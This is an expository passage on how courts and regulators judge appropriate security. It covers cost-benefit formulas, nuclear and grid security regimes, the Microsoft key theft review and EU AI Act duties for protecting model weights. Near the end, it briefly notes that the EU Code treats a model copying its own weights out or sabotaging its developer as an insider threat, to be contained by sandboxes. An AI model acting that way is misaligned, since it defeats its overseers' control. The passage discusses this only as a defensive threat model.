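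If a breach of the customer database would cause £10 million of harm, and a control costing £0.3 million a year cuts the chance of a breach from 8% to 3%, the control reduces expected harm by 5% of £10 million, or £0.5 million. This is more than the control costs, so the company's security is unreasonable without it.

Besides the purchase price of a security measure, an adjudicator would count staff time, business interruptions, any loss of service quality, and new risks that the measure creates as part of its burden. For example, encrypting traffic between two computers can hide an attacker's activity as well as the data. Losses to the public count too, so an AI developer could argue that the burden of a measure that delays a useful model is far greater than its price.

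Lack of money is not a defence in itself. If an organisation creates a serious risk and provides little benefit, the test may require controls that would put it out of business. The ICO, by contrast, took account of Capita's size and resources when it decided how much security the company should have had.

The test measures both sides of the balance by what the organisation knew or could reasonably have known at the time, so it would exclude the kind of hindsight that the First-tier Tribunal rejected in DSG's case. It is a proposal for courts and regulators, and it covers only personal information.

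### When a whole industry is behind

A company may object that none of its competitors had the missing measure either. Hand considered this argument 15 years before the barge case, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather, met a gale the next day, and each lost a barge. Four other tows had taken shelter after receiving a weather forecast by radio. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their radios, which were the captains' own, did not work.

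Only one shipping line equipped its tugs with radios. The court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a suitable set was cheap, fairly reliable, and gave crews warnings twice a day that they could not get otherwise. Common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Courts must therefore decide for themselves what care requires.

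The facts did not fully test this principle. Some tugs had radios and others did not, so Hand could say that there was no custom at all and that those who had them were right. SK Telecom was in a similar position, since both of its rivals already encrypted their SIM keys. Hand's ruling also depended on the radio being cheap, so it does not conflict with DSG's case, where separating the tills would have been expensive.

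The Sedona Conference gives custom more weight against a company than in its favour. If a claimant shows that a company ignored a security measure customary in its industry, the company must justify the omission. A company that followed the custom can use this as evidence, but it counts for less because the whole industry may have fallen behind. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so they could easily fall behind together. They may also keep their security arrangements secret, which would make it hard to show that a custom exists.

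### The Gordon–Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) studied how much a company should spend on security to minimise its own costs. It concluded that the company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss. Readers can easily mistake this limit for a general standard.

In the model, L is the company's loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds no security, so the expected loss is v × L. If the company spends an amount z, the probability of success falls to S(z, v). The net benefit is then:

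[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Each additional dollar a company spends on security reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company should stop when the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

In one of their numerical examples, the potential loss is $400,000 and an attack is certain to succeed without extra security. Under the breach function they chose, spending $100,000 halves the probability of success and so prevents $200,000 of expected loss. Spending another $100,000 would cut the probability from a half to a third, which prevents only about $67,000 more. The best amount to spend is $100,000, a quarter of the original $400,000 expected loss.

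Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad classes of function relating security spending to the probability of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 36.8%. In one class, extremely vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the company does best to spend nothing on it. For one function in that class, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success would otherwise be between about 10% and 70%. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that a database was too exposed to be worth protecting.

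The result rests on several assumptions:

- The company is risk-neutral, so it cares only about the expected loss and not about how bad the worst outcome could be.
- Only the company's own financial loss counts.
- There is one threat, and spending reduces the chance that it succeeds but not the chance that it occurs.
- The company can increase its spending in small steps, with no fixed costs.

Even the customer database does not fit these assumptions well. Its expected loss is £0.8 million a year, so the ceiling would be about £294,000, slightly less than the control's £300,000 cost. Yet the control leaves the company £200,000 better off each year. The ceiling applies when a company can buy security in any amount, but this control may be available only as a whole. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that fixed costs would raise the percentage, and they left open whether their result held for other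 breach functions. For some of those functions, the best amount to spend can approach the entire expected loss. Spending 37% of its expected loss therefore doesn't by itself show that a company's security was appropriate.

Gordon and Loeb also excluded national or public assets and any loss that could be catastrophic. They considered risk-neutrality unrealistic for such losses, because most decision-makers would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. Their analysis therefore does not cover cases like the theft of a dangerous AI model.

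### Gross disproportion

Under the Hand and Sedona formulas, a company may omit a precaution when its cost exceeds its benefit. British safety law requires more. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase the Court of Appeal interpreted in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Lord Justice Asquith described a "computation" comparing the risk with the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, of averting it. An employer may omit a measure only if it shows "a gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

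The employer has the burden of proof, as organisations do in compensation claims under the GDPR. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, quotes the court's remark that cost carries less weight as the risk grows. ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is the everyday name for the same duty.

Safety specialists express the rule as a ratio. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the regulator's views, treats a measure as not worth taking if:

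costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

With a factor of three, an employer would have to spend up to £3 million to prevent £1 million of expected harm. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, uses a factor of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high risks to the public. These rules of thumb come from a public inquiry in the 1980s into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

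British nuclear operators must usually count clean-up costs and other social and economic damage beyond their sites as part of the risk, according to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Operators may count lost profits as a cost, but whether they can afford a measure is irrelevant.

HSE also gives later harm more weight than an ordinary financial calculation would. It discounts future costs by 3.5% a year but future health and safety benefits by an effective 1.5%. Preventing £1 million of harm 20 years from now is worth about £740,000 today at 1.5%, compared with about £500,000 at 3.5%. This could matter for stolen weights, because a thief can keep using them for years.

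### The same calculation for model weights

Suppose a developer can buy a control for $300 million a year that cuts the yearly chance of weight theft from 5% to 2%. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business. These figures, like those for the customer database, are illustrative.

The control prevents 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million a year, so it is a poor investment for the developer. The Gordon–Loeb ceiling on security spending would be lower, at about $37 million.

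Now suppose a theft also has a 10% chance of leading to $100 billion of external harm, for example because criminals use the model in cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids. This raises the expected cost of each theft by $10 billion, to $12 billion. The control then prevents $360 million a year in expected losses, and the developer should buy it.

If the chance of external harm is 5%, the expected cost of a theft is $7 billion and the control prevents $210 million in expected losses, which is less than the control costs. But with a disproportion factor of three, the developer would have to spend up to $630 million, so it would need the control.

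| Losses counted | Chance that a theft causes $100bn of external harm | Expected loss prevented each year | Must the developer buy the $300m control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | Not counted | $60m | No |
| Everyone's | 10% | $360m | Yes |
| Everyone's | 5% | $210m | No |
| Everyone's, with a factor of three | 5% | $210m, which justifies spending up to $630m | Yes |

HSE would do the last calculation slightly differently. It subtracts savings unrelated to safety from the cost of a control, so the developer's own $60 million saving would reduce the cost to $240 million. Dividing this by the $150 million of external harm prevented gives a ratio of 1.6, still well below three.

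The developer, its security and the price of the control are the same in all four rows. The first reason the answer changes is that the tests count different people's losses. A company that counts only its own losses would reject the control, and the Gordon–Loeb model would support that decision. Article 32 and British safety law also count risks to other people. The Sedona test includes harm to "others", but only harm for which the local law provides a remedy. If the victims of a cyberattack had no legal claim for some of their losses, the test would leave those losses out.

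The answer also depends on the chance that a theft leads to disaster. Without a disproportion factor, the control becomes worthwhile when that chance reaches 8%. An expert for the developer could estimate 5% and an expert for the regulator 10%, and neither could prove the other wrong. Companies can use many past breaches to estimate what would follow the theft of a customer database, but there is no comparable record for frontier models.

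The other figures are uncertain too. If the control reduced the chance of theft to 3% instead of 2%, it would prevent only $240 million a year in expected losses, even with a 10% chance of disaster, and the developer would not have to buy it.

The Sedona Conference anticipated the objection that an adjudicator could choose whatever probability produced the desired result. It replied that security specialists have established methods for estimating likelihood, including guidance from NIST and ISO. That is a reasonable answer for common attacks on ordinary databases. For stolen weights, using such methods can make experts state their assumptions, but the experts would still lack the evidence they need to estimate likelihood.

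A disproportion factor helps somewhat because it leaves more room for error. A factor of three lowers the chance of disaster at which the developer must buy the control from 8% to below 3%, whether or not we use HSE's method of counting savings. But the developer still wouldn't have to buy it if the estimated chance were 1%. HSE recommends a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the answer changes when the assumptions do, and considers a calculation more useful when its result is robust. The result in the weights example is not robust, so it remains unclear what a regulator should do when nobody can supply a reliable probability.

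### Do regulators use these formulas?

None of the security decisions described so far rests on a calculation like this. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit read the FTC's statute as calling for a cost-benefit analysis but did not carry one out. The Sedona Conference prefers numbers where they exist and takes no position on whether an adjudicator should apply its test without them.

British safety regulators come closest to calculating the balance, although they use calculations only as supporting evidence. HSE has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion between cost and risk is "gross". It does not let a company rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone, or use one to undermine established good practice. ONR calls the test "primarily a qualitative one". Its inspectors ask what more the operator could do to reduce the risk, and why it should not do it.

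Both regulators start with what they call relevant good practice, meaning controls that normally satisfy the duty in similar circumstances. The ICO used NCSC guidance in a similar way against Capita. ONR looks for practice that is good enough, which may not be the best available, and an operator may choose another method if it reduces the risk as far as the law requires. Calculation becomes more useful when no good practice fits. For a new or unusual hazard, ONR treats existing practice as only a starting point and expects the operator to present a more detailed case.

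Gross disproportion is also under challenge in Britain. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a judge in *Baker v Quantum* called it "an unjustified gloss" on a law that requires only what is reasonably practicable. In November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review that the prime minister commissioned, recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. If "proportionate" meant a factor of one, the developer in the example would no longer need the control when the chance of disaster was 5%.

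The main argument for change is that excessive caution costs money without making anyone safer. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) criticises a radiation target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public near nuclear sites, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. Nuclear regulators can measure radiation doses and compare them with decades of evidence about health. But nobody has similar evidence about stolen AI models, so it is harder to tell when a precaution against theft is excessive.

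In March 2026, the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, and intended to finalise any changes by the end of the year. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations for reforming nuclear regulation. Some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

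## How is security judged when the attacker is a state or the public is in danger?

When nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attack, an authority can still decide in advance part of what counts as appropriate security. Regulators of nuclear sites and electricity grids do this by describing the attacker that a site must withstand, or by approving a site's security plan and punishing departures from it. After a group linked to China broke into officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service in 2023, the US government instead asked an expert panel to work out what had gone wrong.

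### The stolen Microsoft key

*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is a report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts attached to the US Department of Homeland Security. The Board could not fine a company or order it to change anything, and it relied on Microsoft's cooperation.

The thieves had a signing key, which let them forge login tokens as the former Coupang employee had done. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, and it should have opened only those. But Microsoft later began listing its consumer and business keys in one place, without properly updating the software that told them apart. The key therefore gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world" (Exchange Online is Microsoft's email service for organisations). It could have opened other Microsoft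 services too.

The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believed the number of victims was low because the group chose its targets carefully to avoid detection.

The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs of who opened which mailbox, and its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access. They contacted Microsoft on 16 June 2023. Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and took ten days to realise that someone was forging tokens with Microsoft's own key.

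### Why the Board called the intrusion preventable

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It reached this view partly by asking which measures would have stopped the attack. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed doing so. It replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped entirely in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had automated the process for business keys but not for consumer keys, and nothing alerted staff that an old key was still active. If Microsoft had fixed any one of these problems, the key would have been useless by 2023.

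This method invites hindsight bias, because it starts from the attack that happened. But the Board also had evidence from before the theft. Investigators had linked Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA. Attacks on login systems were therefore a known danger, and the Board found that the other major cloud providers had redesigned their systems in response:

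- Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can recognise a forgery. It also replaces keys automatically where possible.
- Amazon derives narrowly limited signing keys, and each signed request authorises only one specific action.
- Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys, so no single key opens every account.

Each technical practice that the Board recommended was already in use by at least one major provider. The Korean regulator had the same kind of evidence against SK Telecom, whose rivals encrypted their SIM keys. Such evidence shows that better protection was feasible, but not what it would have cost Microsoft, whose consumer login system was more than 20 years old. The Board did not estimate that cost. It accepted that each provider should choose a design that suits its own technology, and recommended the practices "or their equivalents".

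Microsoft could say that replacing keys by hand was risky, as the outage had shown. That is a reasonable argument for a short pause, but it does not explain why the company left the old keys active for two more years without an automatic replacement system or an alert.

The Board called for Microsoft to meet the highest standards of security because more than a billion customers, including providers of essential services, depended on its products. The attackers' links to a state did not lower that expectation. The Board wanted cloud providers to design their login systems with advanced state attackers in mind, and suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new features until its security had improved substantially.

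The Board also criticised Microsoft for not knowing how or when the group had obtained the key. The company investigated 46 possible explanations but lacked the logs it needed to establish what had happened. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a system fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Meanwhile, customers had been judging their own risk from a mistaken account. The Board recommended that providers keep logs of access to such keys while the keys are in use and for at least two years afterwards.

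The Board accepted that any one of these failings might be understandable, but it concluded from all of them together that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". A finding about culture can describe a pattern that a list of separate faults would not show. It would be harder to enforce, because an order to improve a company's culture would be at least as vague as the order that the Eleventh Circuit struck down in *LabMD*. The Board did not face this problem because it only made recommendations.

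One of those recommendations was that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) check every year which practices the major providers had adopted and publish the results, including any refusal to answer. The Board could not follow up, because in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. At the time, the Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against US telephone companies. A voluntary inquiry thus needs continuing support from the government as well as cooperation from the company.

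### Sellafield and the plan it did not follow

Sellafield, in north-west England, holds the world's largest stockpile of plutonium. Sellafield Ltd, the state-owned company that runs the site, pleaded guilty in June 2024 to three cybersecurity offences, although nobody had proved that an attacker had stolen anything.

The offences arose from a duty to comply with an approved security plan, which is a duty that does not exist in data protection law. Under *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2003), the operator of a nuclear site must at all times have a security plan approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and regulation 7 requires the operator to comply with it. The written plan sets out how the operator will protect the premises, nuclear material, equipment, software and sensitive information. A prosecutor does not have to show that a missing measure was proportionate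 or widely used, because the operator has already committed to it in a plan that the regulator approved.

According to ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024), the company had broken its plan in three ways:

- By March 2021, it had not arranged annual security checks by an authorised tester on its operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment.
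- By March 2022, it had not arranged the same checks on its ordinary information technology.
- By March 2023, it had not adequately protected sensitive nuclear information on its network.

The two offences about annual checks were hard to dispute, because an authorised tester either had or had not carried out the checks. The third still required a judgement about what counted as adequate. An approved plan can therefore turn parts of a general standard into specific commitments, but the standard still applies.

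ONR's evidence against Sellafield Ltd did not depend on a breach. IENE's *UK Nuclear Waste Site Failed to Heed Warnings Over Cyber Risks* (2024), which reproduces a Financial Times report of the sentencing hearing, says that tests ONR requested in late 2022 found weaknesses that could have let hackers into the network. In April 2022, a subcontractor had emailed himself 4,000 documents, 13 of them marked "official sensitive", without setting off an alert. Sellafield Ltd replied that most were his personal files and that it had lost no sensitive information. The Guardian had reported that groups linked to Russia and China had hacked the site, but the company and the government denied this, and the prosecution did not rely on the claim.

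The two sides disagreed about how bad an attack could have been. An ONR inspector noted in 2023 that ransomware could disrupt work to reduce the site's most serious hazards, and that restoring normal computer operations might take up to 18 months. The company's barrister told the court that an intruder who took over the systems could not have caused a catastrophe. Both statements may be true, because a long delay in dealing with old nuclear waste prolongs a danger even if no hacker can release radiation directly.

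Potential harm mattered because English courts must consider, when sentencing, both the harm an offence caused and the harm it might foreseeably have caused. The Court of Appeal explained this in *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014), an earlier case about fines for very large companies. In the cybersecurity case, District Judge Paul Goldspring found the breaches serious and placed the company's culpability at the high end of the medium range, but noted that there was no evidence of actual harm. The journalist Alexander Martin reports in *Sellafield, UK’s largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings* that the judge attributed the failings to a shortage of qualified staff across the industry. The company had nevertheless assured ONR that it had carried out the annual checks.

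The judge fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253 in costs. He could have imposed an unlimited fine. The fine he imposed was smaller than the £400,000 the company had paid for a health and safety offence the year before, and about 2% of Capita's penalty. Because the state owns Sellafield Ltd, a larger fine would mostly have moved public money from one account to another.

ONR's continuing supervision probably mattered more. A data protection regulator often meets a company for the first time after a breach, but ONR's inspectors had worked with Sellafield for years and could give the site closer attention. ONR (2025) later improved the site's cybersecurity rating, crediting closer supervision, additional resources and more attention from senior managers. These changes happened together, so it is impossible to tell how much the prosecution added. ONR had also known about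 the failings long before it prosecuted, which shows that approval and inspection do not guarantee quick repairs.

### The attacker that a US nuclear plant must withstand

American nuclear regulation goes further and specifies the attacker in advance. This specification is called a design basis threat, and a protected site must be able to withstand the attacker it describes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has set two, one for sabotage that would release radiation and one for the theft of nuclear material.

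The public version of the sabotage threat describes well-trained attackers who carry automatic weapons, are willing to die and may have help from an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the details secret, including how many attackers a plant must be protected against, because an attacker could use them to plan a larger assault.

The operator then identifies "target sets", which are combinations of equipment and staff actions whose loss would lead to a dangerous release. If a pump has a backup in another building, for example, attackers may have to reach both. Under its security plan, which the NRC reviews, the operator must be able to detect intruders, assess the threat, and intercept and stop them before they disable a complete target set.

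The NRC tests the result with a mock attack, called a force-on-force exercise. A team with equipment that simulates gunfire plays the attackers and tries to reach its targets while the plant's guards try to stop it. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC has run these exercises since 1991. The NRC tested each plant every eight years at first, and every three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Inspectors have labelled the outcome "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate".

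A mock attack on a nuclear plant resembles the penetration tests that Capita commissioned, except that the regulator selects the target, whereas Capita chose which systems to test. The mock attackers' abilities also match the design basis threat, so the exercise tests the guards against a known level of attack instead of just producing a list of weaknesses.

This approach avoids part of the problem with the cost calculations for stolen model weights, whose results changed with the probability of disaster. The NRC can ask whether a plant would withstand an attack without knowing whether one will happen once in a hundred years or once in a million. Uncertainty about probability remains, because the Commission still has to decide which attackers are plausible enough to include. But it makes that decision once for the whole industry, before anyone knows which plant might be attacked.

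### Threats left to the state

The design basis threat has an upper limit. Under another NRC regulation, an operator does not have to protect a plant against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or someone else. The rule dates from 1967, when opponents of a planned reactor in Florida argued that it should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. National defence is the government's job, and a private company could not reasonably buy its own air defences. When the NRC revised the threat in 2007, it also left active defence against hijacked aircraft to the military and aviation authorities.

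The division is easier to apply to missiles than to hacking. An air raid plainly comes from an enemy state. A cyberattack may come from a government, criminals, or criminals working for a government. All of them can use the same tools, and the victim may not learn which it was for months. A rule that excused a company from defending against states would therefore be hard to apply during an intrusion, and would give the company a reason to blame a state afterwards.

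The Cyber Safety Review Board did not offer Microsoft any such exemption. It accepted that Storm-0558 was well resourced and highly skilled, but still expected Microsoft to prevent the intrusion. The government also helped. The State Department raised the alarm, the National Security Agency and CISA joined the investigation, and officials used legal powers to obtain a copy of a server the attackers had rented.

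### A penalty without a blackout

The mandatory security standards for the North American power grid specify the measures companies must take rather than the attackers they must defend against. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the standards, under the supervision of a federal regulator in the United States. Companies sort their computer systems by how badly a failure could affect the grid, and the standards require more protection for the most important ones. Some requirements have deadlines, such as checking for new security patches at least every 35 days and removing a dismissed employee's remote access within 24 hours.

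In January 2019, NERC announced a settlement in which an electricity company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations. NERC rated only a minority of the violations as serious on their own but judged that together they posed a serious risk to the grid. The penalty did not depend on a successful attack or a power cut.

A fixed deadline makes a failure easy to prove, because an auditor only has to compare two dates. Without one, Coupang's regulator had to decide whether the company should have replaced a signing key sooner after an employee left. But the number of violations is a poor measure of how vulnerable a company is. One connection left open to the internet could be more dangerous than dozens of late patch reviews, so NERC still had to judge the risk as a whole.

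### Judging before and after the event

The regimes differ mainly in how much an authority decides before anything goes wrong.

| Regime | What is fixed in advance | How the authority learns of failings | Basis for a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | A general standard, supported by guidance | Usually from a breach | Security was not appropriate to the risk |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Nothing binding | From a major incident | None; recommendations only |
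| UK nuclear security | The operator's approved plan | Inspections and tests | The operator did not follow the plan |
| US nuclear security | The attacker, and a plan that the NRC reviews | Inspections and mock attacks | The operator did not meet the NRC's requirements |
| North American power grid | Measures for each class of system | Audits and companies' own reports | The company missed a required measure |

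Inspections reduce the selection effect found in data protection cases, because they also reach organisations whose failings no attacker has exposed. They also make hindsight less of a problem. ONR did not have to decide what Sellafield should have foreseen, because the company had already agreed to the annual checks it missed. And a company that helped write a plan cannot easily complain, as Wyndham and Capita did, that it did not know what the law required.

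Having an authority specify the attacker is less flexible. If it chooses the wrong one, every site it regulates may be unprepared in the same way, whereas a tribunal can correct the ICO's decision if the ICO misjudges what was appropriate for one company. An approved plan can also become outdated between revisions, while the duty to provide appropriate security changes with the state of the art.

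Even when the rules specify the attacker that sites must defend against, the authority still has to judge proportionality by deciding which sites are dangerous enough to need that protection. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a set of proposed rules, would no longer require some stores of spent nuclear fuel to defend against the design basis threat. The NRC reasoned that fuel in heavy casks, with no working reactor alongside, could cause much less harm. That smaller potential harm would no longer justify the same defence, even though the attacker would be as capable as before.

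### Cost, secrecy and paper compliance

Protecting against a fixed attacker is expensive, and operators have to pay even if no attack comes. The NRC expects its proposed changes to save the industry and the agency about $45 million to $52 million a year over 30 years. Only part of those savings comes from guards and barriers, because the changes also cover drug testing and reporting. NRC (2026) argues that the existing rules reflect old threats and technologies, and that operators should have more freedom to choose how they meet a security goal.

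Much of the proposal would replace required measures with required results. A new reactor would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule if its design left attackers no achievable way to cause a dangerous release, even if no guards or staff responded. This is reasonable, because a plant that cannot release much radiation needs less protection than one that can, but it also makes safety depend on the operator's analysis being right. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the changes would weaken protection against attacks that could cause meltdowns, and that their real purpose is to save reactor owners money.

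The proposal would also replace "high assurance" of protection with "reasonable assurance" throughout the security rules. The NRC considers the two phrases equivalent and decided in 2016 that security rules should not demand zero risk. But a court or inspector who had not read that decision might well take "reasonable" to be the lower standard.

Cost can also influence which attacker an authority tells operators to prepare for. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised its description of the threat after 2001. It found the process generally logical but warned that asking the industry for its views while staff were still assessing the threat created an appearance of industry influence. An authority may be tempted to define the attacker as one that operators can afford to stop. A plant could then pass every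 exercise and still be vulnerable to a realistic attack.

Secrecy makes such a problem harder to detect. Outsiders cannot compare a confidential threat with the evidence about real attackers, or judge how demanding a mock attack was. NERC withheld the name of the company that paid $10 million, so its customers could not learn from the notice that their supplier was at fault. Authorities have good reasons not to publish a list of unrepaired weaknesses. But the Cyber Safety Review Board described Microsoft's failings in detail once the company had dealt with the stolen key, which suggests that authorities can often publish their reasoning later when they cannot at first.

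Approval can also produce compliance only on paper. Sellafield had an approved plan the whole time it was failing to follow it, and its assurances to ONR about the annual checks were wrong. A regulator that relies on documents may miss such failures. Direct testing is the best way to find them, and independent testing revealed the weaknesses in Sellafield's network.

The United States is giving nuclear operators a larger part in testing their own security. In April 2026, the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. Operators will then run the mock attacks while the NRC observes one exercise, although its staff had recommended two. The NRC will also stop labelling results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency would still choose the target, that operators' knowledge of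 their sites would make the scenarios more realistic, and that both sides would learn more without a win-or-lose result. Annual inspection hours will fall from 287 to between 149 and 170, and the NRC says the new programme will need about half the resources of the old one.

The exercises will provide weaker evidence that a plant can stop the attacker it is supposed to withstand. An operator that helps to plan the attack also has an interest in seeing it fail, and without a clear outcome, Congress and the public will find it harder to tell whether security is getting better or worse. The exercises can still teach operators a great deal. Operators know their own buildings best, and a plant's staff may report problems more openly if a poor result does not count as a defeat.

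Finally, a site that meets its design basis threat still depends on the state for protection against anything beyond that threat. For a nuclear plant, that protection includes armed forces and air defences that already exist for other reasons. Companies that hold valuable digital secrets have no equally clear arrangement, although RAND thought AI developers would probably need the government's help against the most capable states. An authority that defines which attackers a site must withstand therefore also has to settle who will deal with the others, and whether that protection would arrive in time.

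## What do the law and the developers themselves now require for model weights?

US nuclear regulation describes the attacker that a plant must withstand, but the main laws on frontier AI let developers choose which attackers to defend against. The EU expects developers to name those attackers. California requires them to publish a security plan and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The leading developers had adopted voluntary policies before these laws took effect, and those policies set noticeably different targets for protection.

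### "Adequate" protection under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". These models can do many kinds of task and are capable enough to cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires the provider of such a model to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. "Adequate", like "appropriate", is a standard, and Article 55 does not explain what meets it.

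The closest thing to an explanation is the European Commission's *Recital 115*. A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own. This one lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft among the dangers a provider should consider. It suggests securing model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", so proportionality reasoning applies here too.

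The balance differs from the one in Article 32 of the GDPR. Systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", so harm to outsiders counts directly, whether or not the developer held their personal data. Article 32 requires organisations to take account of the cost of implementation, but neither Article 55(1)(d) nor the recital mentions cost. A developer could still argue that a very expensive measure goes beyond what is adequate, but it would have less support in the text than Capita had under Article 32.

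### The Code of Practice and the attackers a developer must name

Providers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) to show that they comply with Article 55, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Until a harmonised European standard replaces the Code, a provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

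The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the final text of the Code's security commitment. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the "threat actors" its security measures are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". It must also reflect the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models.

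Earlier drafts used RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but the final security commitment doesn't specify a RAND level. Developers set their own goal and must report how far their measures match international standards or other guidance "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". A signatory could therefore choose a goal below SL3, but would have to explain the choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

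The Security Goal resembles a design basis threat, except that the company writes it. It does not expressly mention states, so it is unclear whether developers must defend against them, which is the hardest case. A developer could argue that no company can defend against the most capable governments, and RAND's experts could not agree on whether any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The AI Office could answer that a state is plainly an "expected" attacker for a model with military or intelligence value. The US nuclear rules settled the same question by excluding enemy states.

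Appendix 4 of the Code then lists measures for reaching the goal.

| Part of Appendix 4 | What it is meant to achieve | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders out of the company's network | Multi-factor authentication, limits on sharing devices and accounts, regular software updates |
| Protection of unreleased weights | Control every copy | A register of all devices that hold weights, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, 256-bit encryption |
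| Access through software interfaces | Let people use the weights without being able to take them | Authorisation checks at least every six months, limits on the rate of output |
| Insider threats | Stop theft or sabotage by staff, contractors or the model itself | Background checks, isolated environments for models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Find out whether the other measures work | Outside security reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, a team that monitors alerts |

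Many of these measures, such as multi-factor authentication and regular updates, would have addressed failings that regulators found in the personal data cases. The register is more specific to weights, because it helps a developer keep track of copies it might otherwise forget.

The Code also treats a model that copies its own weights out of the company, or sabotages its developer's work, as an insider threat. None of those regulators had to consider this kind of insider. As a defence, the Code recommends running models inside "sandboxes", restricted environments that limit what software can reach.

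A signatory may replace a measure on the Code's list with another that achieves the same aim, much as the ICO accepted tiering "or equivalent", but must justify the substitution in writing. It may also phase in measures as a model becomes more capable. Several of the most demanding measures apply only "as appropriate", including confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while they are in use. The Code requires a "timely" response to alerts but sets no deadline, so a dispute like the one over Capita's 58 hours could happen again.

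### State of the art, precaution and the exception for weaker models

The Code's recitals go further than Article 32, which treats the state of the art as only one factor among several. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. They also recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where the scientific data does not yet allow a complete assessment. The AI Office can cite this principle if a developer argues that nobody has shown that a theft is likely to lead to catastrophe. The principle doesn't establish how much precaution is enough, since another recital requires measures to be proportionate to the risk.

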